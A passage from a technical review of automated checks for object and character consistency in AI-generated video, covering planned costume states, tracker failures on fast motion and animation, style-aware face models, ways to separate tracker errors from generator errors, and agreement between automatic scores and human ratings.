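*EvoState* (2026) divides a character's appearances into planned states and compares only shots within the same state, so a planned costume change doesn't count as an inconsistency. Suppose a character wears a coat in two shots and a dress in two others. The similarity is 0.85 between the coat shots, 0.83 between the dress shots and 0.55 for each of the four mixed pairs. The average over all six pairs is 0.65, while the average within states is 0.84.

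But if another woman replaces her exactly when the costume changes, the average within states could still be 0.84. The check therefore also needs to compare what should stay the same across states. *EvoState* uses a vision-language model as a judge to compare the face, head, body shape and other features that the script didn't change. A face model could do the same for a change of clothes. If a state appears in only one shot, there is no other shot in that state to compare it with, so only the comparison across states is possible.

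Scripted changes in a character's appearance have to show up on time and then last. *MSVBench* (2026) has a model list the changes in the script, such as torn clothing, wet hair or a wound, with the state before and after each one. Another step rates how clearly each change appears in the video. If the change is clear enough, a final step checks whether the new state lasts. This would catch a wound on the woman's cheek that appears in shot 4 and is gone by shot 6. It would also catch a wound that never appears. An ordinary identity check would give that video a high score because her face never changes.

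Ageing is harder because the face has to change. *VideoMemory* keeps a separate reference picture for each age and makes the later ones from the earlier ones. A check could compare each shot with the picture for the character's age in that shot. The paper's character measure compares every shot with the first, so a character who ages correctly would lose points.

Costume changes can also make one character look like another. In one of *EntityBench*'s stories, a woman named Sadie wears the ornate vest that belongs to another character, Mei. The script describes Mei mainly by her traditional outfit, and Sadie only as a woman with braided hair. A detector searching for Mei could easily choose Sadie, and comparing their clothes would reinforce the mistake. For such a shot, the check should give the face and hair more weight than the clothes, and report "unknown" if Sadie has her back to the camera.

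## Failures on fast motion and on drawn or stylized characters

Most of the models behind these checks were trained on photographs and ordinary video, where objects are usually sharp, move only a short distance between frames and keep their proportions. Fast action and animation often don't meet these conditions, so a check can flag a video that has nothing wrong with it.

### When an object outruns its own mask

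Suppose someone throws the red cup across the café. The cup is 40 pixels wide and moves 60 pixels to the right between consecutive frames. This leaves a 20-pixel gap between its old and new positions, so the two masks don't overlap and their IoU is 0. When a box of width w moves sideways by a distance d smaller than w, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). The cup's IoU would be 30/50 = 0.60 at 10 pixels per frame and 20/60 ≈ 0.33 at 20.

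Checking only every third frame triples the jump to 180 pixels and also causes problems at moderate speeds. A cup moving 15 pixels per frame has an IoU of 0.45 with its previous position, but over three frames it moves 45 pixels and no longer overlaps its starting position.

SAM 2 and RoboProbe's linker don't need this overlap, because SAM 2 compares features and the linker uses appearance and distance. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a jump of 180 pixels adds only about 0.02 to RoboProbe's linking cost. SAM 3 is more vulnerable to fast motion because it pairs each tracked mask with a new detection by IoU. If the tracked mask lags 40 pixels behind the cup, SAM 3 fails to match it to the new detection and starts a second track for the same cup.

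Point trackers have a similar limit. *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) presents DiTracker, which builds on the design of CoTracker3. Its initial estimate is that a point stays where it started. It then searches around that estimate for a better match and repeats the search from the new position. With the published settings, the widest search reaches 96 pixels in each direction. A point on the thrown cup is outside that range after two frames, so the tracker has to reach it in several steps or infer its path from other frames and points.

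### What blur does to a mask and an embedding

A camera records everything that happens while its shutter is open. If the shutter is open for half of each frame interval, the thrown cup travels 30 pixels during the exposure. The smear is 70 pixels wide, but the cup covers only the middle 10 pixels for the whole exposure. The other 60 pixels mix cup and background, so the mask has no correct edge. A generator imitates the blur in its training videos, so the same problem occurs in generated video even though no shutter is involved.

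The mixture also changes the embedding. In the earlier two-number example, the sharp cup's embedding is (3, 4). If the table behind it had the embedding (4, −3) and an equal mixture simply averaged the two, the smear's embedding would be (3.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to the sharp cup's. Real embeddings don't average this exactly, but the similarity can fall in the same way even though the cup hasn't changed.

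A check can reduce this problem by comparing the last sharp view before the throw with the first one after it. But this skips the blurred frames, which are among the most likely to contain real errors. In a boxing clip that Wang and colleagues use to compare generators, ConsisID severely distorts the structure of the boxer's face, while VACE and Kling lose the details that make it recognizable.

### How much accuracy trackers lose

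*Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (Aktas, Markham and colleagues, 2025) tested SAM 2 and three trackers derived from it on 46 real sequences of fast objects. DAM4SAM adds the distractor-aware memory described earlier, SAMURAI adds motion prediction, and EfficientTAM is a lighter version for weaker hardware. Each tracker started from a correct bounding box. The times are for FMOv2, a group of 18 sequences in which an object's boxes in consecutive frames almost never overlap.

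| Tracker | Mean IoU | Median IoU | Seconds for FMOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM4SAM | 0.505 | 0.605 | 1,317 |
| SAMURAI | 0.488 | 0.596 | 516 |
| SAM 2 | 0.461 | 0.591 | 891 |
| EfficientTAM | 0.438 | 0.548 | 410 |

The means are well below the medians because the trackers fail almost completely on some sequences. Every tracker scored 0.001 or less on at least one sequence and about 0.8 or more on another, so a tracker's average is a poor predictor of its score on a particular clip. The sequences with the least overlap also have the smallest objects, so speed isn't the only cause.

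In a sequence of a falling rubber, all four trackers returned no box for one badly blurred frame. Three recovered almost at once, but EfficientTAM returned no box for three more frames. A rule that bridges short gaps would ignore the single lost frame, but a four-frame loss can break a track, just as a hand passing in front of the object can.

Thin objects are even harder to track. Ravi and colleagues report that SAM 2 struggles with fine details, especially fast-moving ones, so the mask of a spinning umbrella may omit spokes that are still visible in the frame.

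For point trackers, Son and colleagues added artificial motion blur to real videos from the DAVIS benchmark. The score is the percentage of visible points that a tracker places correctly, averaged over five distance limits:

| Tracker | Original video | With motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Track-On2 | 79.9 | 53.7 |
| DiTracker | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| CoTracker3 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| TAPNext | 76.6 | 67.4 |
| AllTracker | 76.3 | 66.4 |
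| BootsTAPIR | 73.6 | 59.9 |

Track-On2 is best on the original videos and worst on the blurred ones, so a ranking on clean footage isn't enough to choose a tracker for a chase scene. The artificial blur covers the whole frame, whereas a thrown cup blurs while the room behind it stays sharp, and that may be easier or harder to track.

Speed affects tracking accuracy separately from blur. In another test, Son and colleagues matched points using only the trackers' image features, without the later steps that refine a path. With BootsTAPIR's features, they placed 44.9% of nearly static points correctly but only 23.6% of fast ones. "Fast" meant moving 1.5% to 5% of the picture's diagonal per frame, or 33 to 110 pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 video, so the thrown cup would count as fast. A full tracker should do better than its features alone.

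How a check handles lost points can also change its results. *Learning Long-term Motion Embeddings for Efficient Kinematics Generation* (2026) uses CoTracker3 to compare generators because TAPNext can lose tracks. Repeating the test on the same videos with TAPNext, and leaving each lost point at its last known position, raised the error from 29 to 37 for Wan and from 36 to 48 for Veo 3. Filling gaps this way is especially damaging for fast objects, because a point lost on the thrown cup would be 300 pixels off after five frames.

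### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to examine every frame. For the thrown cup, this cuts the jump from 180 pixels to 60, but it triples the number of detector runs and gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Reducing the jump further would require a program to create extra frames in between. The program would have to guess what the cup looked like in those frames, and a check should not base a flag on such a guess.

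Motion prediction works better for steady movement. If the cup has been moving 60 pixels per frame, the tracker looks for it 60 pixels farther on. If the cup moves 62 pixels, the predicted and real boxes have an IoU of 38/42, or 0.90. But if the cup hits a wall and bounces back at the same speed, the prediction is off by 120 pixels.

SAMURAI ranked first on the fast-object group, FMOv2, where motion prediction should matter most, but behind plain SAM 2 on two of the other three groups. Aktas and colleagues ran SAMURAI with a smaller image encoder than SAM 2, which explains some of its speed and may have reduced its accuracy. Predicting roughly where an object will be also doesn't determine which pixels belong to it. *MOSEv2* reports that SAMURAI does better than other SAM 2 variants at drawing boxes but worse than some of them, such as SAM2Long, at drawing masks.

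*SUMO* (2026) uses a nonlinear motion model, which should handle curved and changing paths better. The paper includes clips in which it keeps track of fast and blurred targets, but a few selected examples are weak evidence. *Inference-Time Temporal Probability Smoothing for Stable Video Segmentation with SAM2* (2026) instead uses motion to carry earlier mask estimates forward and steady the new ones. It relies mostly on the current frame when the motion estimate is unreliable, so it helps least with footage that is hard to track.

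Motion prediction has an extra risk in generated video. If the generator makes a cup jump across a table, a tracker designed for smooth motion may reject the cup's new position and report the cup missing, when the actual error is the jump.

Another remedy is to estimate the camera's movement and subtract it. If the camera pans right at 50 pixels per frame, a cup on the table moves left at the same speed, and subtracting the pan makes it stand still. *Perception Test 2023* (2023), the report on a video-understanding contest, attributes a gain in point tracking partly to modelling camera motion explicitly. Subtraction doesn't suit objects that the camera follows. If the camera follows a running waiter, he stays near the middle of the picture, and subtracting the pan makes him move 50 pixels per frame. The estimate also requires a stable background, and the background in generated video may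 ripple.

Tracking points on a character can help when its bounding box changes size abruptly. When a dancer throws out both arms, her box may double in width within a few frames while the points on her torso barely move. *NetTrack* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to track objects that deform and move fast, but it still needs points that can be tracked through motion blur.

A more robust point tracker may not improve results enough to justify the extra computing time. DiTracker takes its features from a video generator, which has learned how things move from a huge amount of footage. It took 2.45 seconds to track 100 points over eight frames, compared with 0.08 seconds for CoTracker3. At those rates, the 40-second café clip would take about five minutes instead of ten seconds. DiTracker scored only 0.7 points higher under motion blur, but 3.2 points higher on a benchmark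 of real videos with fast movement and frequent occlusion, so the extra time may be justified for crowded action scenes.

### Why drawings are hard to track

Animation often combines fast motion with unfamiliar pictures. Many animators make a new drawing only for every second frame, so at 24 frames per second a character stays still for one frame and then jumps. If the character moves 60 pixels per drawing, its speed alternates between 0 and 60 pixels per frame. A tracker that predicts the average of 30 is off by 30 pixels every time, although viewers see smooth movement.

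Flat colour removes the detail that point trackers rely on. A scratch or a highlight distinguishes one spot from the next on a photographed cup, but on a cup painted in a single red, all the points away from the outline look alike. *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* shows that for a point on a surface without texture, the predicted positions spread out over time and gather around similar-looking areas nearby. A check that measures distances between points might then flag a cup that never changed shape. It might also miss a handle that melted, because the points could slide into the body of the cup and stay there.

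Masks should be less affected, since a dark outline around a flat red cup makes a clear boundary. The tracker in the DynSC-Eval test worked well on simple geometric shapes, but those moved smoothly. A drawn character may turn her head in two frames, and the artist may exaggerate her arms or leave out her nose when showing her from the side.

*Neural Puppet* (2019) gives the same two reasons, missing texture and exaggerated movement, for why matching methods made for natural video usually don't suit cartoons. Its method fits a model of the character to every frame and uses that model to find matching points. On six characters, it matched points more accurately than two general methods, one of which estimated pixel motion. It needs a separate model for each character, which might be reasonable for the lead in a series but not for 30 customers in a café.

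*The Animation Transformer* (2021) instead matches whole regions enclosed by lines. In a drawing of the cup, the rim, the body and the gap inside the handle would each be one region. This avoids the problem of identical red points, and a missing region could be evidence of an error. The method suits clean line art much better than painted or 3D-rendered styles, where lines don't enclose each part.

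Training on animation is the more general solution, but it requires footage in which the correct motion is known. *LinkTo-Anime* (2025) renders 3D characters in the style of hand-drawn animation, so the motion of every visible point can be computed from the 3D scene. Models trained on this data estimated pixel motion better on anime, including a private set of 1,100 images from studios. However, the training pictures have plain white backgrounds and only the characters move, so the improvement may not carry over to finished films with painted backgrounds and a moving camera.

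These results cover matching between drawings, but most current checks use segmentation and point trackers. The benchmark scores for those trackers in the tables above come from real footage, so they don't measure how often a check would lose track of a drawn object. A studio would have to measure that rate on its own finished animation, where it knows which objects should persist.

### Choosing a face model for the style

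A face model trained on photographs may find no face on a cartoon fox, leaving the check with nothing to compare. *MSAVBench* (2026) uses ArcFace to compare the main character's identity across shots and DINOv2 to compare general appearance. DINOv2 can still compare the whole fox when ArcFace fails, but a high DINOv2 similarity is weak evidence of identity, as seen with the generic faces in *EntityBench*.

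*MSVBench*, the benchmark that also checks scripted changes, chooses a face model to match the picture's style. A vision-language model labels the picture "cartoon" or "real". Real faces go to an extractor made for photographs, and cartoon faces to one trained on anime. The benchmark then compares the resulting embeddings. It classifies the style of the whole character in the same way for a separate character score.

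This avoids the most obvious mismatch, but "cartoon" can describe a claymation dog, a newspaper caricature or an anime schoolgirl, and only the last closely resembles the extractor's training data. A film that puts a drawn rabbit beside a live actor needs a separate label for each face, and each character's label has to stay the same throughout the film. If the model labels a semi-realistic woman "real" in one shot and "cartoon" in the next, her two embeddings come from different extractors and can't be meaningfully compared.

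Ten people with backgrounds in animation rated videos from the 20 methods that *MSVBench* tested. The Spearman correlation between the human rankings and MSVBench's automatic rankings was 0.60 for video consistency, which combines faces, whole characters, backgrounds, clothing and relative size. The correlation was 0.54 for VBench's subject-consistency score and 0.67 for ViStoryBench, an earlier benchmark for illustrated stories. MSVBench's overall score had a correlation of 0.94, but it also includes picture quality, motion and how well the video follows the story.

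The face score seems to contribute little to that agreement. Its rank correlation with people's consistency ratings is about −0.25 across 16 methods with published values for both. StoryDiffusion has the highest face score, 89.95, but people rated its videos only 1.80 out of 5 for consistency. Veo 3.1 scored 86.64 on faces and had the highest human rating, 3.68. The raters also judged clothes and scenery, so they may have marked StoryDiffusion down for those. But 14 of the 16 face scores lie between 86 and 90, so the score can do little to separate good faces from bad ones in any style.

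### Recovering a real person from an anime portrait

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, keep the photographic face model and correct what it computes. AIFR adds a small module in the middle of ArcFace, where the model represents the face as a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors. If X is that grid, the module changes it to

X + s × (M ⊙ R).

R contains a correction for each of the 196 grid positions, and M contains a weight from 0 to 1 for each position. The symbol ⊙ means that each correction is multiplied by its weight. The number s, also from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the whole change, so a lightly stylized portrait can get a smaller correction than a heavily stylized one. The rest of ArcFace then computes the embedding as usual.

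For the anime version, Dai and colleagues trained the module on 7,200 portraits of 400 real people, all generated with InstantID. Training moved each portrait's embedding closer to those of that person's photographs. Because ArcFace didn't change, a user can compare the corrected embedding with photographs already on file. The correction adds 2.6 milliseconds per image.

They tested it on 50 other people. "Ranked first" is the percentage of portraits whose closest match was the right person. "Accepted" is the percentage of comparisons between a portrait and the right person that passed a threshold that only one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people pass.

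| Method | InstantID: ranked first | InstantID: accepted | Other generators: ranked first | Other generators: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 94.89% | 75.46% | 78.74% | 52.25% |
| ArcFace retrained on the same portraits | 97.22% | 77.87% | 74.71% | 32.25% |
| StyleID, made for stylized faces | 96.33% | 37.54% | 81.27% | 25.10% |
| AIFR | 96.78% | 92.52% | 80.51% | 60.20% |

For automated checks, the "accepted" columns matter more than the ranking, because a check that flags a character has to use some threshold. StyleID usually picks the right person out of 50, but most of its correct matches fail the strict threshold.

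AIFR's gain shrinks from 17 points to 8 on three generators that were not in its training data, and it still rejects about 40% of correct matches there. Some of these rejections may not be errors by the face model. If a generator draws a portrait that no longer resembles the person, the model should reject it, but the test counts the rejection as a failure.

The test matches drawings to photographs, but an invented anime heroine has no photographs, so a video check would have to correct two drawings of her and compare them with each other. AIFR learned to ignore differences that come from drawing style, such as a narrower jaw or larger eyes. If the heroine's jaw narrows halfway through the film, the correction might remove that change too. The test's similarity threshold of about 0.25 suits matching a drawing to a photograph but is far too loose for finding slow drift within a shot.

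### Changes that the style allows

A check can measure a drawing accurately and still flag it wrongly. Animators often suggest weight with squash and stretch, in which a ball flattens when it lands and lengthens as it springs up. If a ball 100 pixels across flattens to 140 pixels wide and 71 pixels tall, horizontal distances between points on it become 1.40 times their original length, vertical distances 0.71 times, and diagonal distances 1.11 times. With one pair of points in each direction, PDI-Bench's rigidity formula gives 0.29/1.11, or 0.26. That is more than twice the average of 0.118 for real video, although the distortion is deliberate.

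A judge can be instructed to allow some intended changes. Huang and colleagues tell theirs not to count a change as drift if the script, the viewpoint or a character's pose explains it. But a script describes only the ball bouncing. The cartoon style is what allows the ball to flatten, so the check needs to account for the style as well as the plot.

For bouncing objects, the check could excuse a deformation that keeps the area roughly constant and soon reverses, because animators usually try to preserve volume. In the example, the ball's width times its height hardly changes, from 10,000 to 9,940 square pixels, and the ball is round again a few frames later. The check could still flag a cup whose handle melts and never comes back, but it would also excuse a generator's error that reversed as quickly.

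Fast cartoon action creates a similar problem for duplication checks. To suggest speed, an animator may draw a character with six arms, or several copies of her, for a single frame. RoboProbe's duplication score comes from the worst frame it examines, so one such drawing could determine the score for the whole video. Requiring the copies to last several frames would prevent this, but the check would then miss real duplicates that appear only briefly.

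Magical transformation can make every comparison fail. If a witch turns a prince into a frog, the prince's track ends in the middle of the picture, a frog appears from nowhere, and the two have almost nothing in common. These measurements are all correct. A check that has the script can treat the prince and the frog as planned states of one character, as *EvoState* does with costumes, and compare the frog only with later views of the frog. It should also verify the timing, because a frog that appears three seconds before the spell is still an error, as is a prince who returns for one shot with no explanation.

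Without a script, the video may not show whether a character's transformation was intended. A flash of light just before the change suggests magic, but a generator can also produce a flash by accident. The check can report "Prince, frame 412, replaced by frog after bright flash, possibly intended" and leave the decision to the editor.

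## Telling tracker errors from generator errors

Suppose a check flags a red cup because its track ends at frame 310. Either the generator removed the cup or the tracker lost it, and the track can look the same in both cases. An editor can find out which happened by watching the clip, but a studio with thousands of flags needs to know how often the tracker causes false flags and how many generator errors it causes the check to miss.

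### Four combinations

| | Tracker is right | Tracker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator keeps the cup | No flag, correctly | Usually a false alarm, because the track breaks while the cup is still on the table |
| Generator removes or replaces the cup | A correct flag where the cup vanishes or changes | Often no flag, because the track continues on whatever took the cup's place |

The worst case is when the generator and the tracker both make an error, because nothing prompts anyone to check the video. If the cup melts into a red napkin over two seconds, SAM 2 may keep tracking it with high confidence and no gap. SAM 2 did this in PersistBench, where it kept tracking blobs after they had stopped looking like the object.

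A tracker error and a generator error in the same video can also produce a correct flag by accident. If the tracker loses the cup behind an arm at frame 200 and the generator deletes it at frame 310, the check flags the video at the wrong frame, but per-video scoring still counts the flag as correct. Yang and colleagues compared the frame their persistence check reported with the frame an annotator marked in 173 faulty videos. The two were more than 10 frames apart in 39% of the videos. Some of those flags may have come from a tracker error elsewhere in the video.

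### Running the check on real video

Objects in real footage don't vanish or double, so a check that flags either in an unedited real clip has raised a false alarm. Yang and colleagues ran all five of their checks on their 130 real recordings of robot tasks, which nobody had annotated for errors. For comparison, they also gave Gemini 4 Argon 16 frames from each recording.

| Check | RoboProbe, real clips flagged | Gemini alone, real clips flagged |
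|---|---|---|
| Object persistence | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Movement without contact | 17.7% | 8.5% |
| Objects passing through each other | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Robot deformation | 12.6% | 15.7% |
| Object deformation | 8.4% | 13.4% |

For persistence, that is 16 clips against one. With only 130 clips, RoboProbe's true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 19%.

These rates depend on where the researchers set the cut-offs. For each method, they chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is the share of faulty videos flagged minus the share of sound videos flagged. A cut-off that flags 90% of faulty videos and 12% of sound ones has an index of 0.78. A stricter one that flags 75% and 1% has an index of 0.74, so the researchers would have chosen the first, although a studio might prefer the second. They also chose the cut-offs using the full test set, including the real clips, so the false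 alarm rates don't come from an independent test.

The two methods flag almost the same share of generated videos, 28.5% for RoboProbe and 29.3% for Gemini, so a looser cut-off doesn't seem to explain the gap in persistence. RoboProbe's score averages Gemini's answer with the tracking result, so the extra false alarms on real video probably come from tracking. One likely cause is a hand that covers the object until the clip ends, which RoboProbe's vanishing rule wrongly counts as a disappearance.

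AUROC barely registers this problem. It is 0.957 with the real clips and 0.956 without them.

### Why the real-video rate may not carry over

The false alarm rate on real video can overestimate or underestimate the rate on generated video. It is an overestimate for ABot-PhysWorld, one of the five generators. Annotators found a persistence error in 18 of its 130 videos, and RoboProbe flagged 22. If RoboProbe had wrongly flagged 12.3% of the other 112 videos, the same rate as on real video, about 14 of its 22 flags would be false, and it would have caught only 8 of the 18 errors. Its AUROC on these videos could then be at most 0.93, but it was 0.947, so its false alarm rate on them must be below 12.3%.

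This may be because the real robots complete their tasks, which puts a hand in front of the object. In 123 of the labelled videos, the robot never properly carries out the task, so its hand may cover the object less often.

The tracker's error rate on real video may underestimate its error rate on generated videos with strange errors. A generator can produce a cup whose handle has half melted into its side, or two cups that share a rim. Trackers learn mostly from real footage, which contains nothing like this, so they may fail more often or in different ways on such frames. Running the tracker on more real video can't measure this.

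### Rendering the correct video

For some kinds of video, a program can produce the correct result exactly. *Evaluating Design Video Generation* (Deganutti, Cao et al., 2026) studies animated page layouts, in which text and pictures slide, fade or rotate into place. A file specifies the position, motion and timing of every component. A program renders the correct video from this file, and Sora-2 and Veo-3.1 generate versions from the same specification. Any fault the check reports in the correct render is therefore an error in the check.

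The full layouts contain 894 moving components. A detector searches every frame, and the check matches the boxes it finds to the components' known positions. The researchers call a component reliably tracked if the detector finds it in at least 30% of frames. They compared a detector retrained on about 500,000 page layouts with an off-the-shelf version trained on aerial photographs:

| Measure | Correct render | Sora-2 | Veo-3.1 |
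|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably tracked, retrained detector | 81.4% | 55.8% | 52.9% |
| Reliably tracked, off-the-shelf detector | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| Average error in how long a component is visible, retrained detector | 2.87 s | 5.27 s | 5.22 s |

The off-the-shelf detector's counts are badly misleading. They show Veo-3.1 preserving slightly more components than the correct render and far more than Sora-2. With the retrained detector, the correct render is well ahead of both generators, and Sora-2 is slightly better than Veo-3.1. A studio that used the off-the-shelf detector only on generated videos would have ranked the two generators in a different, and probably wrong, order, with no sign that the detector was unsuitable.

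On correct renders, even the retrained detector misjudges how long a component stays visible by an average of 2.87 seconds. The median error is only 0.89 seconds, so a minority of badly tracked components accounts for much of the average.

The share of reliably tracked components falls by 26 to 29 percentage points from the correct renders to the generated videos. Some of this fall occurs because the generators leave components out or draw them in the wrong place. Some may come from the detector, which was trained on the same collection of layouts that supplied the renders and may do worse on a generator's slightly distorted text and pictures. Testing on the renders measures how well the check works on perfect input, but not how much each cause contributes to the fall.

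Running the check on correct renders gives a more realistic maximum for each score. For recognizing the type of motion, where 1 is perfect, the check scores 0.878 on correct renders of a single component against a plain background. On full layouts, it scores 0.690, even after excluding the components it can't track reliably. A common mistake is to classify a fade as a slide, because the tracker records position and size but not transparency. Veo-3.1 scores 0.655 on full layouts, which is well below 1 but close to the 0.690 that a perfect video would get.

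The same control shows that some measures don't work. The check identified the direction of rotation in only 1 of 18 correct single-component renders. It also reported a smaller error in the length of single-component animations for Sora-2 (2.41 seconds) than for the correct renders (3.01 seconds). No generator can follow a specification more closely than a render made directly from it, so these figures can't be used to judge a generator.

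### Using true images of the same scene

If a generator starts from a frame of a real recording, the rest of that recording can serve as a control. It shows the same objects in similar light, so it is a closer match than unrelated real footage. If the check flags an object in both the real and the generated version, the tracker may have trouble with that object, perhaps because it is small or shiny. If the check flags only the generated version, the generator is more likely to be at fault. The control becomes weaker as the two videos diverge, for instance when a hand covers the object in only one of them. PersistBench's real reference videos are this kind of control.

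True images are especially useful when a tracker estimates an object's pose (its position and orientation). Suppose a pose tracker has a root-mean-square error of 1 cm on true images and 3 cm on generated ones. If the tracker's errors are independent of the generator's and equally large on both kinds of image, the squared errors can be added, so the generator's error is √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8 cm. If the tracker's error is 2.5 cm even on true images, the generator's error is only about 1.7 cm, and more than half of the squared error comes from the tracker.

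This calculation relies on the tracker being no worse on generated images. If it is worse, the calculation blames the generator for the difference.

### Using a second tracker or running the first one backwards

If two trackers disagree about where the cup is, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because trackers can fail on the same clips. Suppose each tracker loses the cup in 10% of clips. If their failures are independent, both lose it in 1% of clips, but if the second fails in half of the clips where the first does, both lose it in 5%. SAMURAI and SAM2Long are both built on SAM 2, so they probably share many of its mistakes. A tracker that links separate detections would be a better check on SAM 2, because it doesn't carry a wrong mask forward.

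Checks that use vision-language models can disagree just as much. In *More Memory, Better Videos?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generator keeps characters and props more consistent when it can look back at earlier frames. They generated 30 stories, with 2,824 five-second segments per method, and had a judge mark which of the required characters and props were present. Without access to earlier frames, the generator included 55.9% of them according to Qwen3-VL, but only 36.1% according to a second judge, InternVL3.5. The two judges agreed on 70% to 75% of these items, with a kappa of 0.43 to 0.52.

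However, all four methods of retrieving earlier frames increased the share that each judge marked as present. A comparison between generators can therefore give the same result with a different judge, even when many individual verdicts change.

Running a tracker backwards tests it against itself. The check takes the last mask in a track, follows that object back to the first frame, and measures the overlap with the original mask. This separates two cases that look alike in the forward direction:

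- The tracker jumps from the cup to a napkin that was on the table all along. The backward track stays on the napkin, so its mask in the first frame doesn't overlap the cup.
- The generator slowly turns the cup into a napkin. The backward track follows the change in reverse and ends on the cup, so the overlap is high.

A high overlap therefore suggests that the tracker followed one continuous thing, but that thing may have changed. If the first and last views also look very different, the error more likely came from the generator. The test is of little use when a cup vanishes at once, because there is no final mask to start from. A tracker may also repeat its mistake in reverse.

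### Having another model inspect the masks

Bundele and colleagues add a vision-language model to SAM 3 to judge whether the tracker is still on the right object. The model receives seven frames: two early ones with the object's true box, four later ones with the tracker's boxes, and the frame in question. It is instructed to find the object itself before judging the tracker's box. If it finds a mistake in at least two of three such checks, a second model searches for the object and either supplies a new box or reports that the object isn't visible.

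The verifier was right on 68.7% of 502 decisions from SecVOS, a benchmark of real videos with many scene changes. It detected 60.0% of the tracker's mistakes, and 76.8% of the mistakes it reported were real. Of the system's 88 corrections, 67 improved the track and 19 made it worse. In 17 cases, the correction reduced the average IoU of almost perfect tracking from 0.961 to 0.026.

The verifier would probably miss many silent errors in generated video because the system calls it only after an occlusion or a reappearance, or when the tracker's confidence fluctuates. To save time, the system skips it when confidence is high. A cup that melts smoothly into a napkin may never trigger a call. A check for generated video should also call the verifier at regular intervals, although this would add to the processing time. The system already takes 71.8 seconds per video on one H100 processor, compared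 with 12.2 seconds for SAM 3 alone.

In real footage, a failed identity check on a cup means that the tracker has moved to another object, but in generated footage the generator may have changed the cup itself. A search for the original cup can then help distinguish the two errors. If the original cup is still visible elsewhere on the table, the tracker probably drifted. If it isn't visible and nothing could be hiding it, the generator probably replaced it.

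### RoboProbe's audit agent

Yang and colleagues use a vision-language model as an audit agent to inspect the evidence behind RoboProbe's scores. The agent receives sampled frames with the masks drawn on them, and sometimes measurements of those masks, but never the scores or the human labels. It can accept the evidence, choose a repair from a fixed list, or abstain, but it can't change a score directly. After a repair, the original check runs again on the new masks. This makes it harder for the agent to bias the result towards an expected verdict.

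In one generated video, a robot hand lifts an apple from a plate. From frame 18 to the end, the robot's mask also covers nearly all of the apple, so the deformation check has no visible apple to compare. The agent detects the overlap and reassigns those pixels to the apple's mask. It also selects a later reference frame, because the hand partly hides the apple at the start. The check can then compare ten frames with the reference. The agent is instructed to repair the masks even if the apple looks different later, and to leave the question of deformation to the check.

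The repairs helped most where the masks had failed. In the check for movement without contact, the agent repaired the masks in 52 videos, and AUROC on those videos rose from 0.791 to 0.923. In the object-deformation check, the agent recovered 27 videos that had no usable comparison. Twelve of them contained a deformation, and all 12 scored higher than the other 15. AUROC didn't change for object persistence. In that check, the agent reruns Gemini on the frames around a suspected event when the tracking and Gemini results conflict, which doesn't repair a broken track.

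Abstaining when tracking fails avoids a made-up score, but if the check then drops the video, it can hide some of the generators' worst results. The contact check had no tracking-based score for 301 of 884 labelled videos. In 94 of these, the target object had disappeared or deformed beyond recognition, so the tracker had nothing to find. Yang and colleagues keep these videos in the contact ranking by giving them the median tracking score and ordering them by Gemini's answer.

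### Tracing each failure to its source

The most direct way to find the source of an error is to have a person review a sample of failures. *More Memory, Better Videos?* reports one author's review of 224 selected cases from an earlier run of the experiment. For each required character or prop that the judge had reported missing, the author checked whether its previous appearance was already wrong, whether the system had retrieved a frame showing it, and whether the generator had then left it out. If the character or prop was visible in the finished clip, the judge had made the mistake.

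The judge was wrong in about 27% of the sampled cases. These errors were most common when a character or prop returned after a long absence, or when the script referred to it only by an earlier time. The author also examined 32 control cases that the judge had confirmed, and agreed with the judge on 28. The judge therefore makes mistakes in both directions, so removing 27% of the reported failures would not give the true number.

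The 27% figure comes from one person's inspection of selected cases, weighted to account for how they were chosen. Chen and colleagues present the results as shares of the sampled failures, not as general failure rates. The figure also can't be applied to tracking checks, because the judge was a vision-language model rather than a tracker, and it compared each clip with a written description.

When a check flags a cup as missing, a reviewer would first look for the cup in the picture. If it is there, the reviewer would then determine whether the detector found it, whether the mask covered it, and whether the linking step kept it on the same track. The earliest step that went wrong is the one to fix. The reviewer shouldn't see the check's score beforehand, and a second reviewer should examine some of the same cases.

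Some checker errors can be identified without inspection. In Chen and colleagues' study, the judge returned no readable answer for 91 to 115 of the 2,824 segments, depending on the retrieval method, and the scoring counted every required character and prop in those segments as missing. Only 55 segments had unreadable answers without retrieval, so the rule slightly penalized the retrieval methods. The main results held when the researchers removed these segments.

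### Planting substitutions to find silent errors

A sample of flagged videos can't reveal errors that the check missed. To measure those, a developer needs videos in which the object is known to have changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar for their identity measures. They paired images of two different characters or props from the same story, paired sets of frames showing the same one, and tested whether each measure could tell the two kinds of pair apart.

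DINOv3 separated matching pairs from mismatched ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The median similarity was 0.96 for matching pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones. A vision-language model asked to compare the images did much worse. When both subjects were visible, it called 78% of the mismatched pairs the same individual. A check that relied on this model would miss most substitutions of this kind, even with perfect tracking.

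DINOv3 would probably do worse on a film than it did in this test. The matching frames came from the same clip, with the same light and clothes, and the different pairs showed separate characters or props, not one that had gradually changed. A harder test would replace the red cup with a slightly different red cup while an arm hides it, or blend one into the other over several seconds. The share of these altered clips that the check doesn't flag would estimate its miss rate for such changes.

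## How well the flags agree with human judgments

Researchers compare a check's scores with labels from people who have watched the videos to learn whether it finds the errors that generators actually make. Tests with planted errors show only whether it can find changes that a developer thought of. How well the scores and labels agree depends heavily on what the researchers asked people and which videos they showed them.

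### Asking a question people can answer

People disagree more when the question is broad. For *Video-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for video generators, raters scored "temporal consistency" from 1 to 5, which covers colour, brightness and texture as well as whether objects keep their shape and position. The raters' agreement was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that also works for graded ratings and more than two raters. Raters can give different scores and both be right if one notices flickering light and the other notices a missing cup.

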